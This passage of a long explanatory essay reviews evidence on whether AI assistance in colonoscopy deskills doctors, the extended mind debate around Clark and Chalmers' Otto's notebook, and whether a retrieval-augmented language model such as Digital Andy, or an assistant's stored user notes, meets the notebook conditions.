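| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection in colonoscopies done without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the fall is real, then in about one of every 17 patients examined, the doctors missed every adenoma when they would previously have found at least one. However, they found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, and these are the most likely to become cancer.

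### Did the AI cause the fall?

The last row of the table is the most puzzling because, even with AI, the doctors did no better than they had without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may look good in randomised trials partly because it makes the doctors in the comparison group worse. But something else could have lowered detection in all colonoscopies that winter, and AI may have made up some of the difference. The gap between days with and without AI is only 3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

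Workload is one possible explanation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Budzyń and colleagues list the increase among their study's limitations and explain that Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which left the clinics free to see more patients from their waiting lists. Some of the extra examinations presumably replaced screening ones that the study didn't count, so exhaustion is a less likely explanation than it appears from the raw numbers, while the suspension makes a change in the patients more likely.

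Budzyń and colleagues reply that the patients changed in ways that should have raised detection, since more were men and more had sedation. But they were also slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and the doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. Adjusting for age and sex barely altered the result, but the adjustment only split patients into two age groups, above and below 60. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients, so no adjustment could fully allow for it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends to the possible explanations.

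The fall was uneven. The five women among the doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%. The two clinics that started with the highest rates also fell furthest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, where unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. But they told The Hospitalist that a decrease in several centres and among most of the doctors "points to a genuine change in behavior". A decrease that widespread is unlikely to be the result of one badly run clinic, but winter and the end of screening came at the same time for all four clinics, so they could have produced the same pattern.

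Some doctors accept the fall but dispute its meaning. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study. A doctor who can rely on software to notice growths may spend less effort watching every frame and more exposing the whole lining of the bowel, including parts hidden behind folds. Nobody measured whether the Polish doctors did this. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors call the study hypothesis-generating and say the field needs trials to establish whether the effect is real.

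### How a practised skill fades

The theory behind these worries predates medical AI. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) set it out in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* before anyone had tested it on doctors who use AI. Skilled performance declines with disuse, and more so in tasks that demand a lot of thought than in mainly physical ones. A person can stop practising part of a task while still doing the task every day, as airline pilots do when they leave much of a flight to the autopilot.

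Macnamara and colleagues describe a study by Casner and others of pilots who had trained to fly by hand and then spent most of their careers flying with heavy automation. Their handling of the controls and scanning of the instruments were rusty but largely intact. They had much more trouble keeping track of where the aeroplane was, remembering what came next and recognising when an instrument had failed. Macnamara and colleagues expect AI to cause a greater loss of skill than autopilots, because it takes over more of the thinking.

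They also expect experts not to notice their own loss of skill. Someone who hasn't flown for five years knows they are out of practice, but a surgeon who operates successfully every week with AI guidance has no such warning, because the successes don't show how much of the work was the surgeon's own. Similarly, an endoscopist who misses an adenoma sees what looks like a healthy bowel and may never learn that the adenoma was there.

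Forgetting through disuse doesn't fit the Polish results well, because the doctors still did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, or about 34 each. Osmani doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Cash and colleagues cite the study as evidence that AI may have led to skill decay, but a change of habit would produce the same results.

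Some evidence suggests how AI might change doctors' habits. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and others in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on. In another letter about the Polish study, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov take this to mean that doctors wait for the software to mark something instead of searching systematically. A doctor who gets used to waiting may keep doing it when the AI is off. If that is what happened in Poland, the doctors could still search as well as ever but weren't doing so. That would be no better for patients, but a habit is probably easier to correct than a lost skill.

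Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a clearer case of forgetting, from a 2018 study of accountants by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues. For more than a decade, the accountants had used an automated system that did not involve AI. When their employer took it away, they found they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks. They had not done those tasks for years, whereas the Polish doctors had AI for a few months and only on some days.

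### Doctors in Norway and Japan

Two other studies followed doctors for longer, and neither found a decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tracked 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Six were experienced and seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. The researchers counted colonoscopies that found a polyp, or growth, at least 5 millimetres across. Such polyps are quicker to record than adenomas, which need a laboratory test to confirm.

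| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues note that they tested doctors after AI had been removed permanently, while the Polish doctors were still alternating between days with and without it. They suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary and end once doctors stop using AI altogether. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, which are the main evidence on each side.

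The Norwegian results don't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs roughly from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 2, so the loss could be nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also gained nothing from AI while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues say that some may have disliked it or used it half-heartedly, and removing the software would have little effect on doctors who never relied on it. The inexperienced doctors did benefit, but about 17 months passed between their first and last stages, and the improvement normally expected over that time could hide a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last stage.

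The Japanese study is closer to the Polish one, because its doctors also alternated between working with and without AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, installed AI in half of the endoscopy rooms at one centre and followed 53 doctors for three years. In procedures without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who had started with low rates stayed about the same. This is the best evidence against the idea that alternating must harm unaided performance. But the study covered only one centre, and the doctors may also have improved for other reasons over the three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that finds the study reassuring, notes that the research team included developers of the software.

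*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, raises a different concern, that AI may distract doctors from dangerous growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones. Doctors found larger adenomas significantly more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The differences are too large to put down to chance, but Okumura and colleagues matched similar patients afterwards instead of assigning them at random, so the rooms without AI may have received more people with cancer.

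Based on these studies, a lasting loss of skill among endoscopists seems possible but unproven. A drop in performance on days without AI is more plausible, with one study for it and one against.

### Could the damage go deeper than the skill?

Finding a flat growth among the folds of a bowel is a learned skill, but it also takes basic abilities, such as sustained attention, that doctors use in everything else they do. Cash and colleagues expect AI to do little harm to these abilities because even training barely changes them. Any wider effect of training seems to come mostly from people using their existing capacity more efficiently.

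Their expectation is reasonable, but an ability can be hard to improve without being hard to damage. Many things can ruin eyesight, for example, even though practice does little to improve it for most people. Cash and colleagues also note that schooling seems to raise basic abilities slightly, so years of doing less thinking might conceivably lower them. The colonoscopy studies don't test this because they measured only what doctors found, not how well the doctors could concentrate on other tasks.

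In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), 54 people wrote short essays in three sessions over several months while electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and a third had no help. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between signals from different parts of the brain, and most couldn't accurately quote a sentence from their first essay just after writing it. Although these results seem to point to deeper damage, neither is surprising in people who had done less of the writing.

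The fourth session is more relevant because nine of the ChatGPT users wrote without it. Their brain signals were less strongly connected than those of people who had been writing unaided all along. Kosmyna and colleagues use "cognitive debt" to mean the harm that builds up as people let AI do their thinking.

But nine people are very few, and the comparison was uneven because the unaided writers had already practised writing under these conditions three times, while the nine were doing it for the first time. In a comment on the paper, Stankovic and colleagues also criticise its analysis of the brain recordings and its inconsistent reporting of them. Weaker connections would be hard to interpret even in a flawless recording, because they could mean less effort, less practice or a different way of working. The study didn't test whether anyone's memory or attention had got worse outside the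 essay task, so it gives little reason to reject Cash and colleagues' distinction.

### When does it matter?

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it again. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't cope when something went wrong, because they didn't know how to open an abdomen. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they can deal with many of those complications without opening it. Krakauer would probably call a surgical robot a competitive artefact, but that label covers only what people can't do without a tool and leaves out how often they will need to do it.

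Macnamara and colleagues agree that keeping up a skill may be unnecessary once AI is nearly perfect in nearly all circumstances. They doubt that AI in medicine will reach that level soon, because doctors face new diseases and unusual injuries that no AI system has been trained on. Hospitals also sometimes lose access to their computers, and Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, gives cyber-attacks as an example of how AI support could suddenly disappear.

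For a tool that works most of the time, the answer depends on three detection rates and on how often the tool is available:

*average detection = share of patients examined with AI × rate with AI + share examined without it × rate without it*

If the Polish fall is real and permanent, doctors who are used to AI will find adenomas in 22.4% of patients when it is off. *Colorectal Cancer*, a review of the disease, cites an analysis of 28 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 20%. Applied to the original Polish rate of 28.4%, that increase would give about 34% with AI. If the software were on for nine patients in ten, average detection would be about 33%. The average would fall to the original rate only if AI were off for nearly half of the patients. On these figures, patients would be better off overall even if their doctors depended on the software, but those examined when it was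 off would be worse off.

The answer changes with the rates the Polish doctors actually achieved. They found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI, so the average would be below 28.4% even if the software never failed. The true benefit may well be small for experienced doctors, who have the most skill to lose. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a randomised trial with very experienced doctors, found no improvement in detection. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, another randomised trial, found no clear increase in the detection rate at centres that already performed well, but found a benefit for junior doctors.

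It is also uncertain how much these percentages matter to patients. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, many of the extra adenomas that doctors find with AI are tiny, and no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. Doctors who use AI also remove more harmless growths, which carries some risk. Finding more tiny adenomas with AI and missing more of them without it might both have little effect on patients' health.

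Doctors still need some of their old skill even if the software never breaks down. It can mark only growths that the camera shows, and Levartovsky and Kopylov say that current systems don't warn doctors who have failed to expose part of the bowel or are withdrawing the camera too fast. Doctors also have to reject false alarms.

### Practising without the AI

The usual proposal is to switch the AI off now and then. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation without it, and suggest that hospitals separately track doctors' performance with and without AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov want regular AI-free sessions for trainees, who may otherwise never learn to search properly. The American aviation regulator similarly recommended that pilots periodically fly by hand, after signs that their manual skills were declining.

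None of these works cites a trial showing that such practice preserves doctors' skills. Cash and colleagues list refresher training, and how often people would need it, as open questions. Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

The Polish study gives some reason for doubt. Its doctors worked without AI for almost half of their colonoscopies in the second period, far more than any refresher scheme is likely to offer. If AI did cause their detection rate to fall, this unaided work wasn't enough to prevent it. One reason could be that doctors don't find out what they missed during an ordinary colonoscopy. In a simulation or a recorded examination, an instructor who knows where the adenomas are can point out any they miss.

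## Otto's notebook: when an aid counts as part of the mind

Detection rates can show how well doctors do with and without AI software, but not whether the software was part of their thinking while they used it. The modern debate about such questions starts from *The extended mind* (1998), in which Clark and Chalmers argue that some thinking happens partly outside the head, and that some beliefs are partly outside it too. In a footnote, they say their names are listed "in order of degree of belief in the central thesis", so Clark was the more convinced.

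### From a rotate button to a belief

Suppose three people have to judge whether a shape on a screen will fit a gap. One imagines rotating the shape. Another presses a button that rotates it on the screen. The third, in the future, has a brain implant that rotates it as fast as the computer would. Clark and Chalmers expect readers to agree that the person with the implant is thinking, just like the person who imagines the rotation. But the implant and the button both rotate the shape, and the main difference is that the implant is inside the skull and the button is outside it. Unless the skull matters for some other reason, pressing the button should count as thinking too.

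Under the parity principle, something outside the head is part of thinking if it does a job that people would readily call part of thinking if it happened inside the head. The button that rotates Tetris pieces is a real example, because Kirsh and Maglio had found that players turn pieces to work out whether they fit. The argument doesn't depend on their shaky estimate of the time saved.

Someone could accept all this and still say that beliefs are in the brain. To answer them, Clark and Chalmers describe two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, in which he writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the museum, reads that it is on 53rd Street, and walks there. The argument runs as follows:

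1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, just as people go on believing most of what they know while their minds are on other things.
2. This counts as a belief because of the job it does. It is available when she needs it and, together with her wish to see the exhibition, it explains where she goes.
3. The entry in the notebook does the same job for Otto.
4. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and his belief is partly in the notebook.

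The argument depends mostly on step 2, which assumes functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of what it does, not what it is made of. Rowlands (2009), in *The Extended Mind*, points out that anyone who holds a generous enough version of this view needs almost no further argument to accept the extended mind. If it doesn't matter what a belief is made of, it is hard to see why its location should matter.

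Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but who once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street. Since the two men are the same inside, Clark and Chalmers conclude that the difference between the men's beliefs must lie outside.

An opponent can say instead that both men believe the museum is at whatever address is in their notebook, and that the two notebooks contain different addresses. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds "one step too many" to every explanation of what Otto does. Nobody says that Inga went to 53rd Street because she believed her memory contained that address.

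That reply works only while the notebook is in good order. If rain smudges the page, we have to mention the notebook to explain why Otto is lost, just as we would have to mention Inga's brain if she forgot the address after a blow to the head. So the example doesn't settle which description is better. Clark and Chalmers admit that they are recommending a wider use of the word "belief" than the ordinary one, because they think it explains more.

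### What the notebook has to be like

If Otto had looked up the address once in a guidebook, Clark and Chalmers would be much less willing to say he had believed it all along. They pick out four features of his notebook:

- It is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He accepts what it says automatically when he reads it.
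- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

None of these conditions has to hold perfectly. Otto can't read his notebook in the dark or take it into the shower, but Inga can't consult her memory when she is asleep either. Otto's access is slower, but a person with a poor connection between her memory and the rest of her brain would still have beliefs. Otto also has to look at a page, but Clark and Chalmers reply that the robot in the film *The Terminator* sees its memories displayed before its eyes and still seems to be remembering.

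Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether earlier acceptance is necessary, because people may pick up some beliefs without noticing. The condition matters if someone tampers with the notebook. Suppose a prankster changes 53rd Street to 51st. Otto will trust the entry and walk to the wrong street, so by the other three conditions he now believes the museum is on 51st Street. But if earlier acceptance is necessary, he doesn't believe this, because he never accepted the new address. Clark and Chalmers raise this case but don't decide it.

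Clark's later list of criteria, which Adams and Aizawa quote in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, leaves out the requirement that the person accepted the information earlier. Clark also specifies that automatic trust means trusting the information about as much as a clear memory, and not usually scrutinising it as one would someone else's opinion.

### Being connected to a mind and being part of one

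Adams and Aizawa argue that a connection between two things, however close, doesn't make one part of the other. Nerve cells make muscles contract, for example, but they aren't part of the muscles. Adams and Aizawa call the mistake of assuming otherwise the coupling-constitution fallacy, and they open with a joke that illustrates it, in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. They say that by Clark's reasoning, a rock would become part of someone's memory if they always carried it, used it a lot and trusted it.

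The comparison with a rock is unfair to the argument about Otto. His notebook counts as part of his mind because it does what memory does, and a rock doesn't store addresses, however much he trusts it. Adams and Maher (a different Adams) also deny in *Cognitive Spread* that the main argument commits this fallacy.

But some of what Clark and Chalmers write does invite the charge. They treat a person and a tool as a single cognitive system partly because performance drops when someone removes the tool, as it would if they removed part of the brain. That drop shows only that the person depends on the tool to perform well, as a bookkeeper depends on a desk lamp.

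Adams and Aizawa also propose that a cognitive process must involve what they call non-derived content. A stop sign's meaning is derived because it depends on people agreeing what the sign means, whereas a thought about a tree is about a tree without any such agreement. The ink in Otto's notebook has only the meaning that people have given to words, so by this test it isn't cognitive. They argue that the blocks on a Tetris screen fail the same test, because they are the blocks to be rotated and don't represent them.

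Clark replied that some mental images also depend on convention. Someone can reason by picturing two overlapping circles. The overlap stands for things that belong to both groups, but only because mathematicians adopted that convention. Adams and Aizawa answer that the convention explains what the circles mean on paper, and that something else may give the mental image its meaning. Similarly, nobody could picture a car until someone had invented cars, but that doesn't make the picture's meaning a matter of convention.

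They may be right about the circles, but their test excludes less than it seems to. They say only that cognition must involve *some* non-derived content, and leave open how much. The notebook has none, but Otto's whole process of wanting to see the exhibition, finding the page and understanding it has plenty, because much of it happens in his brain. To exclude the whole process, they need their other claim, that brains handle information in ways that neither tools nor combinations of brains and tools do. Their evidence is that brains can use language, recognise faces and enable people to drive, whereas DVD players, phones and cameras can't. Machines can now do all three, so this list of abilities no longer shows that brains handle information differently, though they may.

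Adams and Aizawa accept that cognition could in principle extend beyond the brain but deny that it does, as Piredda (2017) notes in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*. Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) that minds like ours can already extend into the world without radically new technology. Evidence seems unlikely to settle the dispute without an agreed test for what is cognitive, and Adams and Aizawa concede that psychology has no established one. Rowlands thinks the lack of such a test is the basic problem, and that a good one would also deal with the other standard objections.

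### Could the notebook just be a very useful tool?

The philosopher Robert Rupert accepts nearly everything that supporters of extended cognition say about how much people rely on their surroundings, but *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (Rupert, 2004) argues that embedded cognition explains this reliance just as well. For example, someone looking for a friend in an otherwise empty room can just look for the only thing that moves, instead of comparing everything in the room with a detailed mental picture of the friend. The room makes the task easier, but that is no reason to call it part of the person's mind.

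Needing to study a person's surroundings to understand their thinking also doesn't make the surroundings part of the thinking. As Rupert points out, a historian needs to know about the German economy of the 1920s to understand the invasion of Poland, but the economy wasn't part of the invasion. He concludes that if extended and embedded cognition explain the same facts, we should choose the one that changes our existing ideas less. Extended cognition therefore has to explain something that embedded cognition can't.

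Rupert looks for such an advantage in research on memory and doesn't find one. People easily keep track of a long conversation in their heads, but writing everything down and leafing back through a notebook would ruin the conversation. Inner memory also has quirks that notebooks lack. As Rowlands explains, one of Rupert's examples is that people remember a pair of words better if they think up their own way of connecting them. If the experimenter writes the connecting sentences in a notebook, there is no reason to expect the same benefit when people look the words up. If we count both notebooks and brains as memory, we will find few laws that apply to both.

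Whether this matters depends on how much detail belongs in the definition of memory. If we met someone who could recall word pairs well but got no benefit from inventing connections between them, we wouldn't say they had no memory. That favours Clark and Chalmers's broad definition. But a psychologist who wants to predict what people will forget needs the details. Rowlands says that each side builds its conclusion into its definition, and he sees a danger of stalemate.

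Rupert has the better case when it comes to research. The reminder experiments that Gilbert and colleagues reviewed were informative because they separated what people remembered on their own from what they had arranged to be reminded of. A supporter of extended cognition could describe these as the inner and outer parts of one memory system, but would then make the same predictions as Rupert in different words.

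### Phones, libraries and directory enquiries

If a notebook can hold beliefs, it may be hard to deny that phones, libraries and the whole internet are part of everyone's mind too. The four conditions are meant to limit what counts. Rupert tests them on directory enquiries, the telephone service that looks up people's numbers. It is always available and easy to reach, and callers believe what the operator tells them. So if the first three conditions were enough, anyone with a telephone would already believe the correct number of everyone listed, including strangers, which Rupert calls absurd.

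Applied to some everyday sources, the conditions give roughly these results:

| Source | Constantly relied on | Easy to use | Trusted automatically | Accepted earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's notebook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A friend's number saved in a phone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Directory enquiries | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A guidebook used once | No | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| A library book the person has never read | No | No | Perhaps | No |

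The conditions exclude most of the library, and they apply separately to each item on a phone. A number that someone saved themselves may qualify, but an encyclopedia article they have never opened doesn't. In a foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind* (2008), Chalmers similarly says that parts of his iPhone have become parts of him. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail several of the conditions unless a person was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. That description now fits a great many people, so the main condition still excluding online material is that the person must have accepted the information earlier.

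Clark and Chalmers suggest that other people can also count as part of someone's mind. One partner in a very interdependent couple might hold some of the other's beliefs, and a waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold a customer's beliefs about their favourite meals.

According to Rupert, requiring that Otto accepted information earlier for it to count as his belief creates a dilemma. Dropping the requirement would mean that Otto believes every number in the directory. But keeping it means that a conscious act inside the person decides what gets into the mind, which makes the inner part special and the notebook look more like a tool. Rupert considers instead requiring that the person caused the record to exist, but someone can create an enormous database with one keystroke and have no idea what is in it.

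Supporters of extended cognition can keep the condition and accept that the inner part controls the rest, since they claim only that some parts of the mind are outside the head. A head office, for example, can run a company without being the whole of it. Rupert allows this reply but thinks it leaves little reason to prefer extended cognition. The company comparison doesn't answer him, because a head office also gives orders to suppliers, which aren't part of the company, and the comparison doesn't show whether the notebook is more like a branch or a supplier.

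### Can something that feels nothing do part of the thinking?

Dror and Harnad would deny that Otto's notebook is part of his mind even if it met every condition, because they count only felt states as cognitive. They compare a mind spread across people and objects to a migraine spread across the US government. Calling a toaster and a slice of bread one system adds nothing to what we know about either. They argue that if "cognitive" just means doing a certain kind of job, we could drop the word and talk about complicated systems in general.

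Clark and Chalmers answer that a lot of what psychologists call cognition isn't conscious, including much of how people retrieve memories and understand language. Dror and Harnad agree that people don't know how they come up with the answer to seven times nine, but count doing so as cognitive because the person is conscious at the time.

If only felt states count as beliefs, Inga has no belief about the address on 53rd Street while she is thinking about lunch, because she feels nothing about it then. Clark and Chalmers call this view extreme, but perhaps the most consistent way to deny that Otto has the belief. Counting Inga's stored memory because it helps produce the experience of remembering wouldn't exclude Otto's notebook, which also helps produce his experience when he reads it.

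Dror and Harnad acknowledge that finding a word in memory and finding it through Google feel much the same, and they leave readers to decide whether the hidden machinery of thinking could include Google. They think it doesn't, because tools reach the mind only through the senses. Their objection doesn't depend on distance from the skull. If surgeons moved part of a brain elsewhere and connected it by radio, Dror and Harnad would call the result a body spread over a wider space. So they disagree with Clark and Chalmers about whether it matters that Otto has to read his notebook with his eyes. The Terminator example is unlikely to persuade them, since they might say that the robot's display is inside it.

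### When the parts don't have to be alike

Many of Rupert's objections depend on the differences between notebooks and brains. A later version of the thesis treats those differences as an advantage. Wheeler's *Breaking the Waves* discusses the philosopher John Sutton's distinction between a first wave of arguments, based on parity, and a second, based on complementarity, the idea that inner and outer parts do different jobs that fit together. Menary (2010), in the collection *The Extended Mind*, calls this fitting together cognitive integration.

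Multiplying 47 by 36 on paper shows the idea. The person works out 47 × 6 and writes down 282, works out 47 × 30 and writes down 1,410, then adds the two to get 1,692. The paper can't multiply, but the method works because it stores 282, which most people can't reliably remember while they work out 1,410. Clark and Chalmers had already suggested that children's brains develop to fit the tools they learn with, so the two versions overlap.

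Rowlands gives integration as much importance as parity, and makes a narrower claim about Otto. He says that opening the notebook, finding the page and bringing the sentence into view are part of the process of remembering, but he doesn't say that the sentence itself is a belief. This keeps libraries out of the mind more neatly than the four conditions do, because a book sitting on a shelf isn't part of any such process. But it also gives up the 1998 paper's most striking claim, that the closed notebook in Otto's pocket holds one of his beliefs.

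Supporters who give up resemblance also need a new reason to call the outside part cognitive. Under parity, the reason was that it did the same job as something everyone already called cognitive. Close integration doesn't seem to be enough, since a good violinist and a violin are extremely well integrated, but few people think the violin is part of the violinist. Adams and Maher propose that the whole system has to deal in meanings and take responsibility for them. It isn't obvious that Otto and his notebook together take responsibility for anything that Otto doesn't take responsibility for alone.

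Integration also comes in degrees, and a proponent of embedded cognition can accept every fact about it. Some versions of the complementarity approach may claim only that scientists learn more by studying people and their tools together. That is useful advice, but Rupert could follow most of it without changing his view of where the mind ends.

### Where Kirsh stands

Kirsh is sympathetic to extended cognition and links it to his explanation that external representations help people by reducing the effort of thinking. But this explanation works equally well if all the thinking happens inside the person. Jigsaw pieces stay where someone puts them whether or not the table is part of that person's mind, and a drawing of a triangle is just as easy to measure.

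For readers who doubt extended cognition, Kirsh makes a weaker claim, that much cognition involves "managing external epistemic activity". On this view, the person thinks about what to draw, move or rewrite, but the drawing itself needn't count as thinking. Someone who believes in embedded cognition could accept this and nearly everything Kirsh says about benefits and drawbacks, but not his claim that interacting with physical things is sometimes a necessary part of thinking.

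Kirsh's later chapter "When Is a Mind Extended?" distinguishes extended from embedded cognition and suggests that real extension is only ever brief, according to Colombo, Irvine and Stapleton (2019) in *Andy Clark and His Critics*. That view fits a Tetris player, who needs the rotate button for a fraction of a second, much better than it fits Otto, whose notebook counts as part of his mind partly because it is always available.

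### What depends on the answer

Clark and Chalmers think their view could change how people judge certain wrongs. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, someone who destroys it has injured him as well as damaged his property.

Much of this difference disappears in practice. Rupert discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of elderly people who manage well at home, where familiar objects remind them what to do, but can't cope in an institution. Dennett says moving them separates them from large parts of their minds, while Rupert thinks it takes away cues they depend on. On either view, the move seriously harms them, and a good care home would try to bring the familiar objects along. The two views might still have different legal consequences, since the law usually punishes injury more severely than damage to belongings.

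The answer also affects how we describe the loss of an aid. A believer in embedded cognition would say that Otto without his notebook is the same man in a worse situation, whereas for Clark and Chalmers, losing it changes Otto himself, much as losing some of his memory would. But the choice of description doesn't change what he can do with or without the notebook, or how researchers would measure it. A school can ban calculators from an arithmetic exam without deciding whether they are part of its pupils' minds, because it wants to know what the pupils can do without them.

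## A language model with stored notes, tested against the notebook conditions

Otto's notebook shows him the words he wrote in it. When an AI assistant uses stored notes, software selects some of them and a language model writes a new answer from them. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built a similar system, Digital Andy, and asked whether it was a case of extended cognition. Digital Andy answers questions about Andy Clark's philosophy after looking up passages from his books and papers.

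### How Digital Andy looks things up

Training leaves a language model with a fixed set of numbers, its parameters, which hold whatever it has learned. Researchers can add knowledge by training the model further, as another team did to imitate the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Smart and colleagues used retrieval-augmented generation instead, which leaves the parameters alone and gives the model relevant text to read with each question. They prepared the text in three steps:

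1. They collected 58 of Clark's publications, about 980,000 words in all, and cut them into 7,931 paragraphs.
2. A separate program turned each paragraph into a list of 1,536 numbers. These work like coordinates, so paragraphs with similar meanings end up close together.
3. They put the paragraphs and their coordinates in an online database.

When someone types a question, an app turns it into coordinates in the same way and finds the 20 nearest paragraphs. The app sends the model the question, these paragraphs and an instruction to use them, all in one message, and the model writes the answer.

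Suppose there were only two coordinates. The question "Who is Otto?" might be at (2, 3), a paragraph about his notebook at (2, 4) and a paragraph about robots at (8, 1). The notebook paragraph is 1 unit from the question and the robot paragraph is about 6.3 units away, so the notebook paragraph comes first.

Smart and colleagues tried 20 test questions with and without the look-up. Without it, an OpenAI model from 2023 answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the Germanic origins of the name. With it, the model correctly identified Otto as the man with the notebook. But the model also identified him without the look-up when told to answer as Andy Clark, so its training data probably included Clark's work.

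The look-up made more difference to obscure facts. The system found the answer to a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, only when it searched by paragraph. A version that searched 1,086 longer sections missed it, because a passing mention has little effect on the coordinates of a long passage. Smart and colleagues judged the answers informally, with only one answer per question in each condition, so this is more a demonstration than an experiment.

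### Does the database extend the model?

The claim that the database is part of the model's processing is separate from the claim that the model is part of its user's thinking. Smart and colleagues test only the first. A student who asks Digital Andy a single question the night before an exam is just consulting it, however closely the model and the database work together. Someone else could rely all day on a model that has no database.

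Digital Andy differs from Otto in two ways that might count against the first claim. One is that the model already knew some of what was in the database, whereas Otto presumably can't recall the museum's address. Smart and colleagues don't think this matters. If Inga chose to use a notebook as Otto does, it would guide her in the same way, even though she could have remembered the address. Someone who multiplies 777 by 999 on paper is still using the paper, even if they could have done it in their head.

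The overlap would matter if the model ignored the passages, but it seems to use them. One question was about the "dark room problem", a puzzle for the theory that brains work by predicting sensory input. The model connected the problem with that theory only when it was given the passages.

The second difference is that Otto starts the search himself, whereas with Digital Andy, the app searches the database before the model receives anything. Smart and colleagues point out that one could just as well call the model part of the app. They conclude that Digital Andy isn't a convincing case of extension, although they say in a footnote that the three of them don't all agree on how much this problem matters.

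Newer systems may escape it. In a method called active retrieval, low probabilities in the model's own draft trigger a search, and ChatGPT can search the web without being told to. The answer also depends on what we count as the model. If "the assistant" means the whole product, including the app and the database, the notes were always part of it and can't extend it. Otto's skin is an obvious boundary, even for people who disagree about whether his mind stops there. Software has no such boundary, so the first claim may be partly a matter of labelling.

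### An assistant that keeps notes about its user

The second claim matters more to most people. Suppose a man plans family meals with an assistant that has stored a note about a niece who visits twice a year and is allergic to sesame. He would probably have forgotten the allergy. When he asks for a dinner menu for her visit, the software finds the note and adds it to his request, and the model writes a menu without sesame.

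The man may have told the assistant to keep the note, or the software may have written it after he mentioned the allergy in passing. In 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a list of saved memories that users could read and delete. In 2025 it also let ChatGPT draw on past conversations, which made it harder for users to know what the assistant was using. Deleting a conversation didn't delete a memory saved from it, so someone who wanted to remove a fact might have to delete both.

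The conditions for Otto's notebook give different results for a note the man dictated, a note the software wrote by itself, and the menu:

| Condition | Note he dictated | Note the software wrote | New menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constantly relied on | If he uses the assistant for most decisions | Same | Same |
| Easy to use | If the search finds it | If the search finds it | Yes |
| Trusted automatically | Usually | Perhaps | Depends on the user |
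| Accepted earlier | Yes | Only if he has reviewed it | No |

Many people now use AI often enough to make the first condition realistic, though Otto relies on his notebook even more than they rely on AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 31% of American adults said they interacted with AI several times a day.

Access is usually quick, but it can fail without anyone noticing. If the allergy is one line in a long summary of the family, the search may miss it, as Digital Andy's missed the cat. The man would still get a complete menu, so he may not realize that anything was missed. Otto can also overlook an entry, but he knows when he hasn't found what he was looking for.

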